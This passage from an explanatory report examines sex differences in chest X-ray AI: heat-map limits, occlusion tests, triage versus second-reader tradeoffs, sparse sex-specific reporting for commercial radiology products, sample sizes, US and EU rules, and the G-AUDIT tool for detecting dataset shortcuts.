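If the lungs covered 30.0% of the average man's X-ray and 28.2% of the average woman's, the enrichment would be 64.7 / 30.0 = 2.16 in men and 60.8 / 28.2 = 2.16 in women, so the difference would disappear. Haupt and colleagues did not make this correction. The true difference in area may be smaller than in this example, because radiographers often frame the image around the chest.

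Grad-CAM maps are also blurred. Each of the 64 positions covers a square about 37 pixels wide in a 299-by-299-pixel image, so heat from the edge of a lung can spill over the outline. Haupt and colleagues therefore warn against reading the percentages as the share of the detector's decision that was based on the lungs.

Grad-CAM's record on chest X-rays is mixed. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested it with the same network design on RSNA images. It located pneumonia less well than an average of all the experts' boxes, which was the same for every X-ray. But its maps changed when the researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones, so they reflect something the network learned.

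Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, also found a real signal in Grad-CAM maps. The maps from two chest X-ray networks matched radiologists' outlines better than shuffled maps did, but in one of the networks, only 21% of the heat fell inside the outlines.

If a heat map misses the disease, the error may come from either the network or the map, as Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) point out in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. They compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists on CheXpert images. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but its hottest point fell on the disease about 29% less often than the point radiologists chose.

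Even an accurate map shows where the evidence is but not what the network has recognised there. A chest drain can lie over the lung, so a network could rely on the drain and still produce a map with most of the heat inside the lungs. Chapagai and colleagues used a DenseNet-121 trained on NIH images to test whether the location of the heat reveals the network's mistakes. They measured enrichment over the whole chest, including the heart. On NIH images, enrichment distinguished correct flags from false alarms no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.484. On X-rays from Hanoi, the AUROC was 0.618, but most of the improvement probably came from a different mix of diseases.

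In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts, such as a hospital tag, in training images that included X-rays of hands and knees. The explanation methods they tested did not reliably reveal a shortcut that the user did not already suspect, and some indicated a shortcut when the network was not using one. They did not test Grad-CAM.

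### Hiding part of the image

A more direct test is to hide part of the image and measure how the diagnosis changes. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained networks on PadChest X-rays with a rectangle covering the lungs. The networks still detected pneumonia with an AUROC of at least 0.74, compared with 0.60 for a simple model that used only birth year, sex and the type of view. A radiology resident shown 35 examples of disease in images without lungs recognised only two. The networks must have used information that doctors don't normally use, although the researchers could not always identify it.

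They did not compare men and women, but researchers could adapt the design to the RSNA detector by training and testing the detector on images with everything outside the lungs hidden. The visible areas should be rectangles, so that their outline doesn't reveal the shape of the lungs. If women still had more false alarms, features outside the lungs would be an unlikely cause. If the difference disappeared, researchers could hide the breast area, the shoulders and the image borders separately to find out which mattered.

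Repeating the heat maps on the corrected detector would be easier. If adversarial training works by removing a shortcut outside the lungs, the share of heat inside women's lungs should rise. Haupt and colleagues report these shares only for the uncorrected detector.

### Triage or a second reading

Half of the test patients had pneumonia, a far higher share than in most hospital services. The next table applies the same error rates to 1,000 men and 1,000 women, assuming that 100 in each group have pneumonia.

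| | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 18 | 14 | 20 | 20 |
| False alarms | 198 | 227 | 263 | 248 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 29% | 27% | 23% | 24% |

In triage, a missed case may wait hours for a doctor, whereas a false alarm mainly moves someone up the queue. Haupt and colleagues suggest that a triage service may prioritise sensitivity. Such a service should prefer the corrected detector, even though its sensitivity gap is larger. It misses four fewer men and no more women than the uncorrected detector, but raises about 14 more false alarms among 2,000 patients. Choosing the uncorrected detector for its smaller gap would be levelling down, because it would miss more men without detecting pneumonia in more women.

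Priorities are different when the detector is used as a second reader, checking X-rays that a doctor has already read. The doctor will have found many of the cases, and a false alarm can lead to another scan, unnecessary antibiotics or a hospital admission. Suppose the doctor finds 80% of cases, regardless of whether the detector finds them. Then only about one of the corrected detector's four or so extra detections is a case the doctor missed. The correction would add about 16 false alarms for each additional case found, compared with about three in triage.

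Correcting the detector spares about 14 women a false alarm but gives one to 29 more men. This service should therefore choose the uncorrected detector if it wants the fewest false alarms overall, or the corrected one if its main concern is the burden on women. Haupt and colleagues think the smaller difference between the sexes could be valuable in this setting, but its value depends on how a hospital weighs false alarms in women against those in men.

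Neither service has to keep the published thresholds. A sensitivity of about 80% is low for triage, so a hospital would probably lower the threshold until the detector found, say, 95% of cases in each sex. A second-reader service could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms in both sexes. If the corrected detector's higher AUROC in women is real, the detector might do better for them in both settings. To find out, a hospital would have to set the same minimum sensitivity for both versions and count the false alarms among its own male and female patients.

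## Products on the market and the rules for testing them by sex

Most of the networks described so far are research models, but companies also sell AI products for reading scans and X-rays. Hospitals depend largely on published tests to know how well these products work in women. Walston, Takita and colleagues reviewed 545 such tests of 252 radiology products in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (2026). Only 77 of the tests, covering 52 products, reported both the make-up of the patients and the product's performance broken down by sex, age or ethnicity.

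### What the published tests report

In November 2024, the team searched PubMed and a register of AI products approved for sale in Europe. The table shows how many studies described their patients by each attribute, and how many of these also gave results for each group.

| Attribute | Gave numbers of patients | Also gave performance |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 of 453 | 59 |
| Age group | 79 of 545 | 40 |
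| Race or ethnicity | 45 of 545 | 8 |

The first row leaves out 92 studies in which the sexes can't be compared, such as those of breast or prostate scans. In 307 of the remaining studies, the researchers counted the men and women they tested but did not publish separate results for each sex, which they could have done without testing more patients.

Reporting has not clearly improved over time. The odds that a study reported results for any group rose by about 4% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 4% to a rise of 13%. Manufacturer funding made no clear difference either, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a halving or near doubling of the odds. Chest X-ray products did better than most, with 24 of 79 studies reporting results for some group. The most tested product, Lunit Insight CXR, had 34 studies, while 135 products had only one.

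A manufacturer may have tested its product by sex without publishing the results. Walston and colleagues point out that regulators don't require companies to publish the evidence they submit. The *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* covered 20 products approved in Japan and found none whose official documents gave performance by sex, age or ethnicity.

In the United States, researchers could link only 2.5% of 1,357 cleared AI devices to a registered prospective trial, according to HealthDay. Even a trial with equal numbers of men and women can leave some women out. A researcher quoted in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* found that a third of radiology trials excluded pregnant patients.

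An overall result leaves room for a large gap. If a product's sensitivity is known only for all patients together, the lowest value it could have in women is

lowest sensitivity in women = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / women's share of the sick patients

If a product's overall sensitivity is 84% and women make up 47% of patients, its sensitivity in women could be as low as 66%. A gap this large is unlikely, because the product would have to detect the disease in every sick man, but the overall figure doesn't exclude it. Walston and colleagues use women's share of all patients in this calculation, which is correct only if the disease is equally common in both sexes.

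### How many patients a test needs

Results by sex are informative only if the test includes enough sick men and sick women. Suppose the true sensitivity is p₁ in one sex and p₂ in the other, and p is the average of the two. The number of sick patients needed from each sex is

n = [1.96 · √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. For sensitivities of 85% and 80%, the two terms in the bracket are 1.053 and 0.450. The square of their sum is 2.26, and dividing that by 0.05² gives about 905 sick patients of each sex. Walston and colleagues call this the Wilson formula, but it is the standard formula for comparing two proportions.

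| Sensitivity in the two sexes | Sick patients needed per sex | All patients per sex if 10% are sick |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 85% | 140 | 1,400 |
| 85% and 75% | 250 | 2,500 |
| 85% and 80% | 905 | 9,050 |
| 85% and 82.5% | 3,410 | 34,100 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many patients. A hospital that sees 200 cases of a disease in each sex every year would need four and a half years of images to detect a gap of 5 percentage points. Gaps in false alarms are much easier to study because there are more healthy patients. If 10% of patients are sick, about 1,000 patients of each sex are enough to distinguish a specificity of 85% from one of 80%.

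Walston and colleagues applied the formula to products that detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays. Of the 21 datasets used to test them, 14 (67%) were probably too small for an analysis by sex. The total number of patients can be misleading. One dataset had 5,887 people, but only about 18 of them (0.3%) had tuberculosis.

The standard behind the 67% is also lenient, because it corresponds to the first row of the table, a gap of 10 points. Only the largest dataset, with 23,954 people, would include enough women with tuberculosis to detect a gap between 85% and 80%, assuming the disease was equally common in both sexes.

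Large studies of rarer diseases have the same problem. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* analysed 45,602 women, yet 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases. Some proposed standards would also be too low. According to AuntMinnie, the MIT Critical Data group suggested that every device should eventually be tested in trials of at least 2,000 patients, with subgroup analyses planned in advance. If half the patients were women and 10% of each sex were sick, a 2,000-patient trial would have 100 sick patients of each sex, too few for any row of the table.

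Small studies can still be useful if they publish their results by sex, because those results can be pooled. Seven studies with 130 cases in each sex would together have 910 in each, about enough to detect a 5-point gap. The studies would have to test the same version of a product at comparable thresholds, and differences between hospitals would increase the number of cases needed.

### Sex gaps in products already on sale

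Walston and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence either for or against bias in commercial products. Their review could not settle the question because it recorded whether studies gave results by sex but did not compare those results. Their data sheet had columns for performance in men and in women, so pooling these figures would be a natural next step. Of the studies with results by sex, one had 8 patients and another, the tuberculosis study, had 23,954.

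The commercial skin cancer network mentioned earlier showed no significant sex difference, but one product's result is weak evidence about the others. The gaps found in research models also may not carry over to commercial products, which may have been trained on far more varied images than the three public X-ray collections provide. However, companies sell their products to many hospitals, and a network that performs equally well for both sexes at one hospital may not do so at another.

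### Binding duties and advice

Rules could require manufacturers or hospitals to carry out the missing tests. Walston and colleagues describe a circular problem in which regulators lack the data to base rules on, and the data stay incomplete because no rules require them. The main documents differ in whom they address and whether they are binding.

| Document | Addressed to | Binding? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
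| FDA guidance on AI devices | Manufacturers | No | Draft published in January 2025 |
| US rule on decision support tools | Hospitals and other providers with federal funding | Yes | Compliance due since May 2025 |
| EU AI Act, data governance | Manufacturers | Yes | Applies to medical devices from August 2028 |
| STANDING Together | Creators and users of datasets | No | Published in 2025 |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical AI as devices (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). FDA clearance means that a product performs adequately for its intended use, but it doesn't guarantee equal performance in men and women. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 covers the whole life of an AI device, including how developers should deal with bias. According to *AI as health care*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, developers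 are expected to validate performance across representative populations. This partly addresses a 2020 complaint by Larrazabal's team that the FDA's guidelines did not list sex among the characteristics to report.

The FDA still planned to finalise the document in the spring of 2026, according to MedTech Dive. The document is on the B-list, the lower of two priority levels, in an FDA list of planned guidance. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

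Finalising the draft guidance would not make it legally binding. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". The same applies to the agency's 2014 guidance on sex-specific data, which recommends that device makers enrol suitable numbers of men and women in clinical studies and analyse the results by sex. Manufacturers may still follow such advice to avoid questions during the FDA's review.

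Retraining a network can change the gap in its performance between the sexes even if its overall performance stays the same. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance on plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes to an AI device and how it will assess them. A manufacturer that assesses only overall performance would miss a new gap between the sexes.

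### The US rule on decision support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination on grounds including sex in health programmes that receive federal money. The *Notice of Final Rule* (2024) extended this explicitly to patient care decision support tools, a category that includes diagnostic AI. Hospitals and other covered providers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use a measure of sex, race, age or certain other attributes as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

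This wording fits image networks badly. A network that receives only an X-ray can infer sex from the image, but it has no input that measures sex. The duty to identify tools therefore may not cover it, though the general ban on discrimination still does. The rule also places the burden on hospitals, which often have no results by sex from the manufacturer and too few patients to produce their own.

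The rule remains law, although a federal court struck down parts of it in October 2025. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the decision affects only provisions on gender identity. The section on decision support tools is not among those the court listed. The American College of Radiology described enforcement plans as less clear after the health department changed its priorities, removed online advice on compliance and reorganised.

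### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act, reproduced with the latest changes in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires manufacturers of high-risk systems to use training, validation and test data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. Manufacturers must examine the data for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act also requires the instructions for use to state, where appropriate, how the system performs in specific groups of people. Of all the rules here, this comes closest to requiring published results by sex, but the meaning of "where appropriate" is open to dispute.

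These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, amended the Act to move the start date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The previous date was 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The start was postponed partly because technical standards are missing. A manufacturer that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. No official standard yet defines how many women a representative dataset needs.

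Some products may never have to meet the duties. If a company sells a model in the EU before the start date, it can keep selling new units afterwards as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The amendment also lets the European Commission limit duties under the AI Act where other product laws, such as those on medical devices, already give equal or better protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify these cases.

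The amended Act lets manufacturers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards if they can't otherwise detect or correct a bias. Hospitals may now do the same, but the Act states that this permission does not oblige them to check for bias. The permission matters less for sex than for ethnicity, because EU data protection law does not count sex itself as sensitive data.

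### Describing datasets

Developers can check a dataset for problems before training a network on it. STANDING Together is a set of 29 recommendations that Alderman, Palmer and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, after an international consensus process. One part is for the creators of health datasets, who should document who is in the data, which groups are missing and what limitations are known. The other is for people who use a dataset, who should consider which groups an AI system might harm and test its performance in them. Walston and colleagues cite the recommendations to support their own advice that researchers publish demographic data even when they expect no difference between groups.

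This kind of documentation would show a buyer how many women are in a dataset, but not whether a network could use sex, or something related to it, as a shortcut.

### An audit for possible shortcuts

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool that researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA developed for the second question. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported the tool's publication in *npj Digital Medicine* in July 2026. G-AUDIT takes in the images, their diagnostic labels and any recorded attributes, such as the patient's sex or the year of the image, and calculates two numbers for each attribute.

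The first is utility, which measures how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains after learning the attribute. In the earlier example of a hospital with 7,000 X-rays of men and 3,000 of women, knowing the patient's sex reduces the uncertainty from 0.658 to 0.646 bits. The team also adjust the result for chance and scale it so that an attribute identical to the diagnosis has a utility of 1.

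The second measure is detectability, or how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. The researchers train a ResNet-18 to predict it and compare the predictions with the recorded values. For diseases that change the image, they train separate networks for sick and healthy patients. Otherwise a network could predict that a patient is male only because the image shows a disease more common in men. An attribute with high values on both measures is a possible shortcut.

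Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to the 2019 ISIC collection of 25,331 skin images, divided into malignant and benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

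The year and the size of the image were the most likely shortcuts, probably because they indicate which camera or clinic an image came from. The networks could still detect the original size after the team resized every image to the same dimensions. ICT&health gives the example of a clinic that treats mostly high-risk patients and uses a different camera from a general practice. A network may learn to associate that clinic's camera with cancer.

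To estimate the possible harm, the team added an artificial mark to the images, made it as informative about the diagnosis as the real attributes, and trained networks on the marked images. When they reversed the link between the mark and the diagnosis in the test images, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was perfectly visible and a real hospital would rarely have exactly the opposite pattern.

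Sex ranked near the bottom, so it is unlikely to be a strong shortcut for skin cancer in this collection. Networks trained on the collection may still serve men and women unequally, because utility measures only whether cancer is more common in one sex, not whether it is harder to recognise. The scale also makes moderate differences look small. In the hospital example, the disease is twice as common in men, yet knowing a patient's sex removes less than 2% of the uncertainty about the diagnosis.

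Drenkow and colleagues suggest that their tool could have found the chest drain shortcut automatically. But it would have needed a record of which patients had drains, and the original NIH labels did not include this. Where such records exist, a developer could run the audit separately on men's and women's images, because a drain may be a better clue to pneumothorax in one sex than in the other, even if sex itself has almost no utility.
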